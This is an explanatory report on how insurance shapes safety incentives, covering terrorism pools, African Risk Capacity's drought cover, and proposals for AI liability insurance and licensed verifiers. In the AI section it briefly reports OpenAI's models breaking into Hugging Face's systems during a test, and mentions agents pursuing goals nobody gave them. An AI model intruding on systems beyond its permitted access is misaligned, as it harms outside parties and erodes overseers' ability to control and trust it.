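Britain set up its own pool, Pool Re, in 1993 after Irish Republican Army bombings in London led reinsurers to withdraw. Pool Re is a mutual owned by the insurers it reinsures. It builds a fund from the premiums it charges them and pays the British government for a guarantee in case the fund runs out.

Because Pool Re collects premiums before an attack, it can charge riskier buildings more. It has long charged higher rates in central London than in most of the country and has offered discounts for protective security. The American program charges nothing until an attack happens and then charges everybody the same percentage, so it cannot use its own price to charge riskier buildings more.

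Australia's terrorism pool charges more for buildings in the centers of large cities than for those in small towns. France's pool charges by the size of the property, regardless of location. Neither pool gives an owner a lower premium for putting up a barrier.

Pool Re's discounts come closest to practice-based rating for terrorism, but they apply only to the terrorism part of the premium. Even at the American standalone price, a 5% discount on a $200 million tower would be worth $5,540 a year, and at the embedded price it would be worth $270. A discount of that size might persuade an owner to fill in a security checklist or train the reception staff, but it would not pay for rebuilding an entrance. High uptake could also reflect selection, because owners who already had barriers would be the first to claim the discount. The discount also gives owners no reason to act unless the insurer passes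 on the saving.

### When protection moves the attack

If attackers switch to an easier target, an owner's precautions can increase the danger to other buildings, a problem that terrorism discounts have and fire sprinkler discounts do not. Suppose three similar buildings would each lose $500 million in a successful attack. Attackers try to hit one of them in 3% of years, and an attempt succeeds 80% of the time. The probability that they choose a particular building is proportional to their chance of success there. The first owner then installs barriers that cut the chance of a successful attack on that building to 20%.

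| Expected yearly loss | Before | After the first owner installs barriers |
|---|---|---|
| First building | $4.0 million | $0.3 million |
| Second building | $4.0 million | $5.3 million |
| Third building | $4.0 million | $5.3 million |
| Total | $12.0 million | $11.0 million |

The first owner's expected loss falls by about $3.7 million, but the three owners' combined expected loss falls by only $1 million. An insurer that covers just the first building could offer a discount of up to $3.7 million. If the barriers cost $2 million a year, the owner would install them, and the three owners together would be $1 million worse off. Lojack has the opposite effect on others, because it also protects other people's cars.

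An insurer that covered all three buildings would gain only $1 million from the first owner's barriers, so it would not offer enough to pay for them. But protecting all three buildings would cut the total expected loss by $9 million, to $3 million, for barriers that cost $6 million. Pool Re comes closer to covering all the buildings than any one American insurer, because it reinsures much of the British market. The calculation fails if there is a fourth, unprotected building, or if the attackers target a crowd instead. In the 2017 attack at London Bridge and Borough Market, the attackers used a van and knives, and many local businesses lost trade behind a police cordon though their property was undamaged.

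Good evidence suggests that terrorists change their methods when security improves. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Their finding doesn't show how often a bomber turned away from one office tower goes to the next one, which an insurer would need to know to price security barriers.

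Two other economists, Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani, argued that if owners spend too much on defenses that divert attacks to each other's buildings, cheap government-backed cover could help by making them spend less. On this view, the moral hazard that insurers normally try to prevent would do some good. The argument is strongest for visible defenses at a building with many similar neighbors. It is much weaker for precautions that attackers can't see or that limit the harm once an attack has begun, such as shatter-resistant windows and a rehearsed evacuation. An insurer that wanted to avoid diverting attacks could limit its discounts to these precautions. Engineers could also check most of their benefits without guessing how often attacks will come.

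## Disaster pools for governments: cover tied to preparedness plans

Several regional pools sell governments insurance against droughts, storms and earthquakes. Most of these policies pay according to a model of the disaster, not the government's actual losses, so the pools that sell them have little reason to charge a well-prepared country less. One pool, African Risk Capacity (ARC), instead requires a government to have an approved plan for using a payout before it can buy insurance.

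### Why governments pool disaster risk

After a disaster, a government can take money from other budgets, borrow, or appeal to donors, who may take months to respond. It could also save in advance, but a reserve large enough for a severe drought would go unused in most years.

A pool lets several governments share one reserve. Suppose five countries each have a 1 in 10 yearly chance of a drought that calls for $10 million of quick aid. If they save separately, they need $50 million in total. If their droughts are independent, a shared reserve of $20 million is enough in more than 99% of years, because three or more countries rarely have a drought in the same year.

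Pooling saves less when the members are neighbors with similar weather. ARC's first pool, in 2014, insured Kenya, Mauritania, Niger and Senegal, and all but Kenya qualified for a payout in the first season. The three had paid $8 million in premiums and were due $25 million, according to Claims Journal's *Drought Triggers ARC Insurance Payout In Africa's Sahel Region* (2015). A pool therefore needs members in different climates, or reinsurance.

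### How a parametric policy pays

Parametric cover pays when a measured or modeled index passes a trigger, whatever the actual loss. The insurer can pay quickly because it doesn't have to send anyone to assess the damage.

For drought, ARC uses software called Africa RiskView, which converts satellite rainfall data into estimates of crop and pasture losses. The software combines these with data on household vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought has affected and what it would cost to help them, and this estimated cost is the index.

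The government chooses how bad a drought must be before the cover starts and how much cover to buy. Suppose its policy pays 25% of the modeled response cost between $20 million and $60 million, which gives a policy limit of $10 million:

payout = 25% × (modeled response cost − $20 million), up to $10 million.

If the model estimates that a drought has affected 800,000 people, at $50 each, the index is $40 million and the government gets $5 million. Suppose a drought of this size has a 10% chance of happening each year, and one that brings the index to $60 million, for which the government gets $10 million, has a 2% chance. The expected payout is then 10% × $5 million + 2% × $10 million, or $700,000 a year. If the pool adds $300,000 for expenses and capital, the premium is $1 million, which is 10% of the maximum payout (the "rate on line").

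The index can differ from the real loss, a problem known as basis risk. If the rain is good but locusts eat the harvest, the government in this example gets nothing. It can also get a payout for a drought that did little harm.

### A reward for reducing damage, but no discount

Now suppose the government fills grain stores before each season to avoid buying food at drought prices. This cuts the actual cost of relief by a quarter, to $30 million in the milder drought and $45 million in the severe one, and saves an average of $1.3 million a year. The table compares the parametric policy with an ordinary policy that pays 25% of actual relief costs between the same two thresholds.

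| Average yearly effect of the grain stores | Parametric policy | Policy that pays actual losses |
|---|---|---|
| Government's saving if its premium stays the same | $1.3 million | $975,000 |
| Insurer's saving on payouts | $0 | $325,000 |
| Largest discount the insurer's saving could fund | $0 | $325,000 |

The parametric policy creates no moral hazard, because the government gets the same payout with or without the grain stores. The government keeps the whole benefit of reducing the damage, just as it would without insurance. But the grain stores don't save the pool any money, so it has no reason to offer a discount for them.

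That would be enough if the government bore the whole cost of a drought, but households bear much of it, and foreign donors pay for much of the relief. If donors would have paid 60% of the relief bill, the grain stores save the government only $520,000 a year, and it may not think they are worth building. A premium based on rainfall doesn't change this, so the pool can push governments toward preparedness only through its conditions.

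A lasting fall in household vulnerability is a partial exception. Africa RiskView includes data on vulnerability, so the fall could lower the modeled cost and therefore the premium once ARC updated the data. But the expected payout would fall too, so the lower premium would mostly reflect reduced cover.

### What ARC requires

The African Union set up African Risk Capacity (ARC) in 2012. Its agency trains officials and reviews plans, and its mutual insurance company sells the policies. A government can't buy a policy without a certificate from the agency's board. ARC's *Criteria for Granting Certificates of Good Standing* (2016) requires the government to sign ARC's treaty, adapt Africa RiskView to local conditions and confirm that the results look right, keep up with any membership fees, and get an Operations Plan approved.

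A working group of national officials and specialists writes the plan. According to African Risk Capacity's *Contingency Planning*, it has to cover:

- the national bodies that respond to disasters, and how they coordinate;
- the crop surveys and warning systems that identify who needs help;
- the country's history of the hazard, and its effects on households in each region;
- the government's response in four scenarios, with no payout or a small, medium or large one, including its partners and logistics.

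A committee of independent experts scores the plan, and a subcommittee of the board reviews it. The board can approve some activities and reject others. Governments have to submit an updated plan every two years.

When a payout is likely, the government must write a second document, the Final Implementation Plan, explaining how it will spend the money in the current disaster. African Risk Capacity (ARC) pays only after the same chain of reviewers has approved this plan. ARC's *Contingency Planning Process* requires aid to start reaching people within 120 days of the payout and bars spending the money on general investment. Each activity should also finish within six months. Auditors check the spending afterward, and a government that departs from its plan faces penalties based on how serious the breach is. It can lose its certificate, in which case ARC puts any payout from a current policy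 into escrow.

ARC's conditions cover how aid is distributed, so a government can qualify without building a grain store or an irrigation canal. ARC also doesn't reward governments for exceeding its standard, and cyber insurers' minimum requirements have the same weakness.

The requirement leads governments to write plans. In January 2026, Rwandan officials met ARC to finish adapting the drought model and begin a national plan, according to AllAfrica's *Rwanda Advances Drought Preparedness Through Risk Modelling, Operational Planning* (2026).

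### The drought that the model missed

Malawi paid about $5 million for drought cover for the 2015–16 season. The rains were poor, and the government declared a national emergency in April 2016. In its own assessment, 6.5 million people were short of food. The Africa RiskView estimate was 20,000, according to The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout*, so the policy paid nothing.

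Checks on the ground traced the mistake to the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen. Many had switched to a 90-day variety, and that season's rain came at an especially bad time for the faster crop. When ARC changed this one assumption, the estimate rose to two million people. In November 2016, ARC announced a payout of about $8.1 million. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Drought* reported that Malawi still had to wait for approval of its Final Implementation Plan.

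In *The wrong model for resilience*, on ReliefWeb, the charity ActionAid blamed major defects in the model, the data and the process. The insurance company of African Risk Capacity (ARC) rejected this and said it had worked closely with Malawian experts to adapt the model, according to VOA. ARC also argued that the corrected result confirmed the software was sound. The software may be sound, but Malawi's payout depended equally on the crop assumption. Even the corrected estimate was less than a third of the national figure of 6.5 million people, although some of them may have been short of food for reasons other than drought.

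As a condition of entry, ARC required Malawi to check the model before buying the policy, but the check missed what farmers were growing. A government can evidently meet such a condition formally and still be badly prepared.

Correcting the model after a drought also weakens the case that parametric cover avoids moral hazard. If a pool pays whenever a government proves that the model missed real hardship, it is partly insuring actual losses. But ARC would have lost its customers' trust if it had refused to pay. *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024) reports that Malawi hesitated to keep paying premiums after 2016, and that some people involved came to believe that governments could negotiate payouts.

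The problem returned in 2021, when a satellite rainfall record from the American weather agency NOAA deteriorated. Africa RiskView missed a severe drought, which affected policies in Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritania and Niger. ARC did pay, but only after long negotiations with its reinsurers. When a pool uses one dataset for many countries, an error in the data can distort the estimates for all of them at once, even if their weather is unrelated.

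### Did aid come sooner?

Ward and colleagues' evaluation, which the British government commissioned, covers 19 payouts in 11 countries from 2020 to 2023 and examines five of the responses in detail. In two of those five, the policyholder was the World Food Programme (WFP), a United Nations agency that can buy its own ARC cover alongside a government's.

| Policyholder and disaster | ARC paid | Aid first reached people | Sooner than usual aid? |
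|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi, drought | June 2022 | November 2022 | No |
| Mauritania, drought | July 2022 | July 2022 | No |
| WFP in Mauritania, drought | March 2022 | May 2022 | Yes, by a month |
| Madagascar, Cyclone Batsirai | March 2022 | February 2022, in small amounts | No |
| WFP in Madagascar, Cyclone Freddy | May 2023 | May 2023 | No |

All except Malawi met ARC's 120-day target, but the target was a poor measure of speed. Two days after Cyclone Batsirai, Madagascar's president handed out a small amount of food, which officials later counted as part of the ARC response. The other distributions came nine or ten months after the storm, largely because the money was held up in the treasury. In Mauritania, the government's aid arrived within weeks of the payout, but the payout came so late that the hungry months before the harvest had already begun.

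The five policyholders mostly carried out the activities in their plans, but all were late, by between one month and more than a year and a half. In Malawi, local councils chose recipients in their own way, and accusations of favoritism halted the program in some areas. By the time it restarted, the price of maize had risen so much that the government gave out more food and less cash than planned, which Ward and colleagues regard as sensible.

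ARC aims to pay within 30 days. For 16 drought payouts, the median time from the end of the season to payment was 116 days, or 68 days excluding countries that had disputes over basis risk. One of the main causes of delay was the Final Implementation Plan, a condition of payment that was meant to speed up aid but took about 60 days to get from draft to approval. Ward and colleagues recommend a faster process, perhaps with more of the approval done before the disaster, and suggest that ARC consider dropping this second plan for cyclones.

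In three of the four responses where the effect on households could be judged, people had begun selling animals or other belongings, or cutting back on food, before the aid arrived. The aid still met urgent needs, but it was usually too small. The 14 ARC payouts with usable figures covered an average of 20% of the estimated need, and nine covered 10% or less.

ARC says that a payout no faster than traditional relief brings no economic gain over it, and so cannot justify the cost of running ARC. Four of the five responses were no faster. Five is a small number, but Oxford Policy Management (2025), which carried out the evaluation, describes the same pattern of money arriving early and aid arriving late, and also found it in earlier phases of its work.

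The evidence on preparedness is more encouraging. Ward and colleagues conclude that ARC contributed significantly to coordination and response planning. Officials in Malawi particularly valued the working group, which brought together ministries, academics, aid agencies and insurers. But all three countries studied in detail had disaster policies before they joined, and the World Bank, United Nations agencies and others were also training their officials. The evaluation has no comparison group of similar countries outside ARC, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the entry condition. Most payouts also lacked the monitoring reports that ARC asks for, so ARC can hardly tell which governments deserve a penalty.

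### Faster money without a plan

ARC is the only regional pool that makes payouts depend on an approved plan. The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), founded in 2007, charges governments according to the modeled risk they transfer to it, so a country with more hurricanes pays more for the same cover. It gives no discount for evacuation drills or stocks of emergency food.

CCRIF pays much faster. Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in late October 2025. On October 31, CCRIF announced a $70.8 million payout based on modeled losses from wind and storm surge. It advanced $8 million on November 3 and promised the rest by November 13, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A separate rainfall policy added $21.1 million. Jamaica had received $26.6 million after Hurricane Beryl the year before, The Royal Gazette reported.

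The comparison with ARC is not entirely fair, since a drought develops over months and a hurricane lasts days. ARC's two completed cyclone payouts took 25 and 71 days. A fast payment to a finance ministry doesn't guarantee fast aid, as Madagascar's experience shows.

Melissa killed 45 people and did more than $9 billion of damage in Jamaica, according to the Jamaica Observer's *CCRIF describes Hurricane Melissa as "most defining event" of 2025* (2026). The two payouts totaled $91.9 million, about 1% of the damage. Even a policy that paid actual losses would have had little effect on Jamaica's incentive to prevent damage if its limit had been this low.

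The World Bank approves a loan called the Catastrophe Deferred Drawdown Option in advance, so that a government can get money quickly after declaring an emergency. To qualify, the government needs a disaster risk management program that satisfies the bank. The program can include building codes and land-use rules, so this condition can cover prevention as well as relief. The bank reviews the program before the disaster, when a delay does less harm. Since the government has to repay the loan, it has the same financial reason to limit the damage as it would without the loan.

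### When donors pay the premium

Malawi, Madagascar and Mauritania paid only 5% of their ARC premiums in one year and 10% in the next, according to Ward and colleagues. Donors paid the rest, mainly through the African Development Bank and the German development bank KfW. (An undated article, Garowe Online's *AU member states urged to ratify Africa Risk Capacity (ARC) Treaty*, puts Mauritania's share at 50%, so the terms may have changed.)

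A subsidy on this scale would make a risk-rated premium nearly useless as an incentive. If ARC took 20% off the $1 million premium in the earlier example to reward good preparation, a government paying the full premium would save $200,000, while one paying 5% of it would save only $10,000.

The subsidy has the opposite effect on the entry condition. At full price, the government pays $300,000 a year more than it can expect to get back, so it may not mind losing its certificate. With the subsidy, it pays $50,000 for an expected $700,000 in payouts, so it has a much better reason to write a plan. But most of that reward is foreign aid, and donors could attach the same condition to a grant without an insurer. ARC also has to be willing to turn away a government even when donors have offered to pay its premium.

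ARC once thought premium subsidies would make the pool less sustainable, but by 2017 it considered them necessary for its survival, according to an evaluation annex published by Britain's development ministry, the FCDO. The subsidies have since helped the pool grow from between four and six countries in its early years to 14 in 2021–22. But in three of the 11 countries Ward and colleagues examined, only an aid agency had ARC cover, because the government could not buy a policy for financial or other practical reasons.

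## AI liability cover today and proposals to make it compulsory

AI developers have no equivalent of the regional disaster pools, which governments set up with donors' help to get cover that was hard to buy elsewhere. In late 2026, developers depended on commercial insurers, who sold them far less cover than a catastrophe could cost. Several researchers proposed legally requiring them to buy more. Most of these proposals concern frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

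### What a developer can be made to pay

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so harm that no court would hold a developer liable for can't affect the developer's premium. Suppose a precaution prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, but victims could win compensation for only a quarter of it. The precaution saves the insurer $2.5 million a year, so that is the largest discount it could afford to give.

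In the United States, a person harmed by an AI system usually has to prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. A 1996 federal law shields websites from most claims over what their users post. It may protect AI companies less, because their models help create the content, according to a Moody's report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Authors have sued OpenAI over copyright, and the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT have also sued the company.

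OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months, CSIS reports. A company that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million through a model's mistake can recover at most $200,000. The main exception is copyright, where the large developers promise to cover legal claims against their customers.

These caps don't bind outsiders, who would suffer much of the harm in a catastrophe. The AI company Hugging Face, for example, had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July 2026. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

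European law is becoming somewhat stricter. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The injured person must prove that a defect caused them harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove a defect, a court can presume one. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a hacked company. It also does not require developers to insure. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks the revision keeps the features that made the 1985 version largely ineffective. The EU withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

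### Silent cover and exclusions

A business that uses AI typically has general liability insurance for injuries and property damage, professional liability insurance for faulty work, and perhaps a cyber policy. Most of these policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, an arrangement insurers call silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is under silent cover, according to Hindustan Times. A business with silent cover pays the same premium no matter how carelessly it uses AI.

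When a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI (known as silent cover), it is uncertain whether it covers AI losses until a court decides. Cyber policies, for instance, often cover the acts of a "user". If the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, the insurer may refuse to pay for damage caused by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own).

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance in 2025. Of the 112 combinations, it classed 13 as available, nine as limited and the other 90 as excluded. That count overstates the gap in cover, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. It can insure against physical injury under general liability cover, data breaches under cyber cover, and biased hiring under employment cover.

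Insurers are obtaining permission to exclude AI explicitly from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By mid-year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, which does not name the review behind the count. The news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI.

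The 2,369 figure counts filings, so it can include the same wording many times. For example, 60 insurance groups filing once in each of 49 states would produce 2,940 filings. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG has filed one but says it has no current plans to use it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to avoid those that impose AI exclusions, so competition may keep some exclusions out of policies.

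Some exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley's removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could therefore lose cover for a claim because the person suing it alleged that AI was used, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

CSIS regards these exclusions as a harsh form of regulation that will slow AI adoption. Their effect on safety is less clear. A solvent business that loses silent cover must bear its own losses, so it has more reason to use AI carefully. A business that could not pay has less to lose, and its victims may get nothing. The insurer does not reward care in either case, because an exclusion treats careful and careless customers alike.

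### Specialist policies

A few insurers sell cover written for AI. The table gives the highest limits reported in 2026.

| Insurer | What it covers | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by an AI model | $50 million |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI systems that meet its safety standard | $50 million |

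Munich Re and the customer agree on how accurate a model should be, and the policy pays if the model does worse. Suppose a lender's model screens 50,000 mortgage applications a year, with an agreed error rate of 2%. If 3% of its decisions are wrong, the 500 extra errors trigger a payment. Munich Re can test the model before setting a price, because a few thousand trials are enough to measure a 2% error rate.

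Insurers often underwrite specialist AI policies using simulated tests of this kind, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. A large developer may value the audit more than the insurance money, because it reassures regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the system and accepted some of the risk.

AIUC only insures companies that hold a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, with outside tests every quarter. A company that fixes its agent to pass is therefore responding to the threat of being refused cover rather than to the price.

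Specialist policies can leave large gaps in cover. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. The black-box exclusion could remove most of the cover for a frontier model, since Anthropic concedes that developers can't fully control what their models do. One policy defines AI as a system that pursues "human-defined objectives". An insurer might argue that this definition excludes an agent pursuing a goal nobody gave it, which is the kind of accident that worries many safety researchers most.

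### How much cover frontier developers have

OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that its insurance did not pay the full amount. Both companies have considered using investors' money to pay for future lawsuits.

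In the registration statement for its initial public offering, Anthropic warned that a catastrophe caused by AI might be too big for any one insurer, and that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the money or expertise to cover it (quoted in National Law Review). It added that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. The statement took effect on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

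Companies list risks liberally in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. Nearly a third of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing deal with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But people in the insurance business also describe a shortage of cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

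Anthropic could pay for a lot of harm without insurance. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Its share sale in November was priced to raise about $79 billion more. But it has also promised hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing companies, so it may not have the money when victims make claims.

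### A narrow mandate

Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurance already rewards safer AI products. Microsoft promised in late 2023 to protect customers of its AI tools from copyright claims, and its competitors made similar promises within months. Smaller companies bought insurance to match these promises, and had to adopt the safeguards that insurers required. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, which could gain from compulsory cover, and Trout consults for it.

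This works because customers care about copyright claims against themselves. They have much less reason to demand that a developer insure against harm to strangers, so Trout proposes making that cover compulsory. Frontier developers would have to insure against a short list of named catastrophic harms, with a policy limit of about $2 billion, and could not insure themselves through captives. The cover would come from a mutual owned by the developers or from a pool that insurers have to join.

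The short list of covered risks is meant to keep the insurer focused on catastrophes. An insurer that also covered copyright and defamation would receive far more of those claims, and might save more money by hiring good lawyers than good safety engineers. Cyber insurers have already shifted somewhat toward relying on lawyers.

A captive would defeat much of the purpose of compulsory insurance, because the developer's own subsidiary would set the premium and any discount for safety would only move money within the group. CSIS calls a captive a "balance sheet partition". It could still protect victims. If a developer put $2 billion into a captive that its other creditors could not claim, victims could collect the money after the developer went bankrupt. A captive that bought reinsurance would also bring in an outside insurer, but only for the part of the risk it passed on.

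A mutual would give developers a reason to inspect each other. If five developers shared losses equally, a $2 billion claim would cost each one $400 million, so the developer that caused it would bear 20% of the loss. Under the nuclear industry's second layer of cover, the owner of a single reactor bears about 1%. The mutual could also charge its riskier members more.

However, nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, while AI developers compete for the same customers. A developer would be reluctant to show an unreleased model to a mutual that its rivals own, and the members might use safety conditions to keep out a new competitor. The mutual would probably need independent inspectors who keep each member's secrets from the others.

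In a compulsory pool, insurers would take small shares of a risk that none of them wanted alone. A $2 billion limit divided among 100 insurers comes to $20 million each, less than half of what Munich Re already offers one customer. But an insurer with 1% of a risk it did not choose has little reason to study it. The pool would need a joint staff of underwriters and engineers, as the American nuclear insurers have.

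The mandate would do little to solve the judgment-proof problem for the richest developers. Anthropic had enough cash in June to pay a $2 billion claim more than 60 times over, so it already had a full financial stake in preventing the first $2 billion of harm. Compulsory cover would move that stake to an insurer. Safety would improve only if the insurer rewarded or required precautions that the developer had overlooked or neglected. Shavell's analysis suggests that if the insurer could not tell good precautions from bad ones, the developer would have slightly less reason to take good ones. The case for the mandate is stronger for a developer with $200 million, which would otherwise ignore nine-tenths of a $2 billion loss.

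### Damages for near misses

A $2 billion policy would also not cover most of the cost of a much larger disaster. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for such disasters before they happen. He argues that courts should hold developers liable for some dangerous activities without proof of carelessness, and should award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. He also wants legislatures to require liability insurance.

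Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage in the kind of incident that leads to a $500 billion disaster one time in 1,000. No company could pay for such a disaster. In a simplified version of Weil's scheme, the court would add $500 million (1/1,000 of $500 billion) to the $10 million. After 1,000 such incidents, developers would have paid $500 billion in added damages, the cost of the one disaster expected among them.

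The developer would then have a large incentive to prevent even small accidents of that kind, and compulsory insurance could ensure that it was able to pay. But many American states forbid insurers to pay punitive damages. Unless legislators changed those rules, the extra award would fall on the developer, and its insurer would have no reason to charge for the danger. The court would also have to estimate the chance of disaster. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the right addition would be $50 million, and a court would have little evidence for choosing between the two figures.

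### Making other developers pay

Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability would make frontier developers cover harm that one of them caused but could not pay for. Suppose a developer with $2 billion of insurance and $30 billion of available assets causes $100 billion of harm. Its insurer pays $2 billion and the developer pays $30 billion. If four other developers split the remaining $68 billion equally, each pays $17 billion.

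Shared residual liability differs from the Price-Anderson arrangement for reactors, in which the operator that caused the accident pays the same second-layer charge per reactor as every other operator. Under shared residual liability, the responsible developer pays first and can lose everything. The scheme therefore barely changes that developer's incentive to be careful, and it gives competitors a strong incentive to watch the developer.

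Developers would need some power to act on what they learned about each other's safety practices. A developer that found a rival's safety testing inadequate could not order it to improve unless the law or a joint agreement allowed that, and an agreement among competitors to slow each other down could break competition law. The scheme might also bankrupt careful companies along with careless ones. A developer with $10 billion could not pay a $17 billion share, so the others would owe more. Expecting this, they might want to keep small developers out of the market, including safe ones.

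### Insurers or licensed verifiers?

All these schemes need somebody who can judge whether a developer is being careful. One candidate is an independent verification organization, a private body with a government license to check AI systems against safety goals. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and paid for the CSIS report that recommends it.

Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets the state license up to five verifiers in a trial starting in July 2027. Developers can choose whether to take part, and if they do, courts can consider the verification in a lawsuit. A bill in Ohio goes further. Courts would presume that a verified developer is not liable for the risks covered, unless the claimant has clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as hiding a danger from the verifier.

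A draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would make verification compulsory for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have to retain a verifier within a year and repeat the process every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

Weil objects that a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier will look for a lenient one. Companies selling risky bonds shopped for favorable credit ratings in the same way before the 2007–08 financial crisis. He prefers to rely on insurers, because an insurer that approves a dangerous system can lose its own money.

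CSIS replies that the government would license the verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules prevent some conflicts of interest, but a verifier would still depend on fees from a developer that can switch to a competing verifier. Insurers have a similar weakness. Cyber insurers had their own money at risk, yet brokers sent customers to the insurers that asked the fewest questions.

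CSIS also expects insurers to use verifiers' reports but still make their own judgments. That could work in Connecticut, but it might work less well under Ohio's bill, because a verified developer would rarely have to pay. Its insurer would then expect fewer claims even if the system were unsafe, and would have less reason to look for faults the verifier missed.

### CSIS's alternative to a mandate

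CSIS would not make insurance compulsory. It thinks insurers would offer more cover, and price it better, if the government helped them get information. Licensed verifiers are one of the four measures it proposes.

Another proposal is a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously and with some legal protection, as pilots report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The law would require them to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. The database would address the shortage of claims data more directly than compulsory insurance would, and it would help regulators even if insurers never used it. Protecting people who report incidents is especially important here, because a company whose premium rises with each report will be tempted to keep quiet.

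CSIS also wants state and federal officials to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be, and to make insurers declare whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London ordered its insurers to make the same declaration for cyber risks from 2019. Declarations would end silent cover. A business that learned it had no AI cover would have a reason to buy a policy whose price might depend on its precautions.

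The fourth measure is a federal backstop, which Congress would prepare but introduce only in stages. CSIS draws on a sketch by 37 authors from insurers, AI companies and research groups, including AIUC and Anthropic. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses from a catastrophe, and an industry-funded pool would cover the next tens of billions. The government would pay only for losses beyond that. The authors prefer this arrangement to the US terrorism insurance program because it leaves more of the loss with companies that could prevent it.

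Two insurance law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated. They point out that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that its measures would speed up that market's development. The disagreement matters less for catastrophes, since specialist policies so far cover at most $50 million.

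### Can a mandate work without willing insurers?

The most practical objection to a $2 billion mandate is that nobody sells that much cover. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million, less than a sixth of the required sum. The 37-author sketch proposes a private layer of $500 million, a quarter of Trout's limit. That figure is not a measured ceiling, but it carries some weight because several of the 37 work for insurers or brokers. A law requiring cover that developers could not buy would in effect forbid them to operate.

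A mutual could overcome this because the developers have the money. A pool of insurers might too. In 1956 the nuclear pool offered four times as much liability cover as any other American industry had been able to buy, about the same jump as from $500 million to $2 billion. But a reactor accident mostly affects one region, and the nuclear insurers concentrated their cover in a single policy for each site. A fault in one AI model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses that the same insurers cover under other policies, so insurers would have to include those losses in their calculations before joining an AI pool.

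### Small developers and public rules

Requiring the same limit of every developer would burden small ones most. At the nuclear pool's premium of 0.22% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $4.4 million a year, and insurers would probably charge much more for a risk they understand less well. Legislators could exempt small companies, as the draft federal bill does for verification, or raise the required limit as a developer's models become more capable.

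A revenue-based exemption would exempt the companies with the least to lose. In Texas, compulsory bonds for oil drillers seem to have reduced pollution partly because many small producers could no longer operate without cover. If a company with little revenue can train a dangerous model, the case for requiring it to insure is stronger than the case for requiring Anthropic to, even though the cost might put it out of business. A requirement based on what a model can do would reach such companies better than one based on revenue, but the insurer or regulator would first have to measure the model's abilities.

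Another objection is that legislators might leave safety to insurers and put off writing public rules. Insurers have no duty to consider harm they don't pay for, and voters cannot remove them. Schwarcz and Wolff think this happened with cybersecurity. CSIS replies that legislation on cybersecurity was slow and narrow, while insurers kept up with the technology. Insurance and public rules can coexist, as they do in nuclear power, where reactor operators must satisfy both their insurers and a federal regulator with much greater powers.

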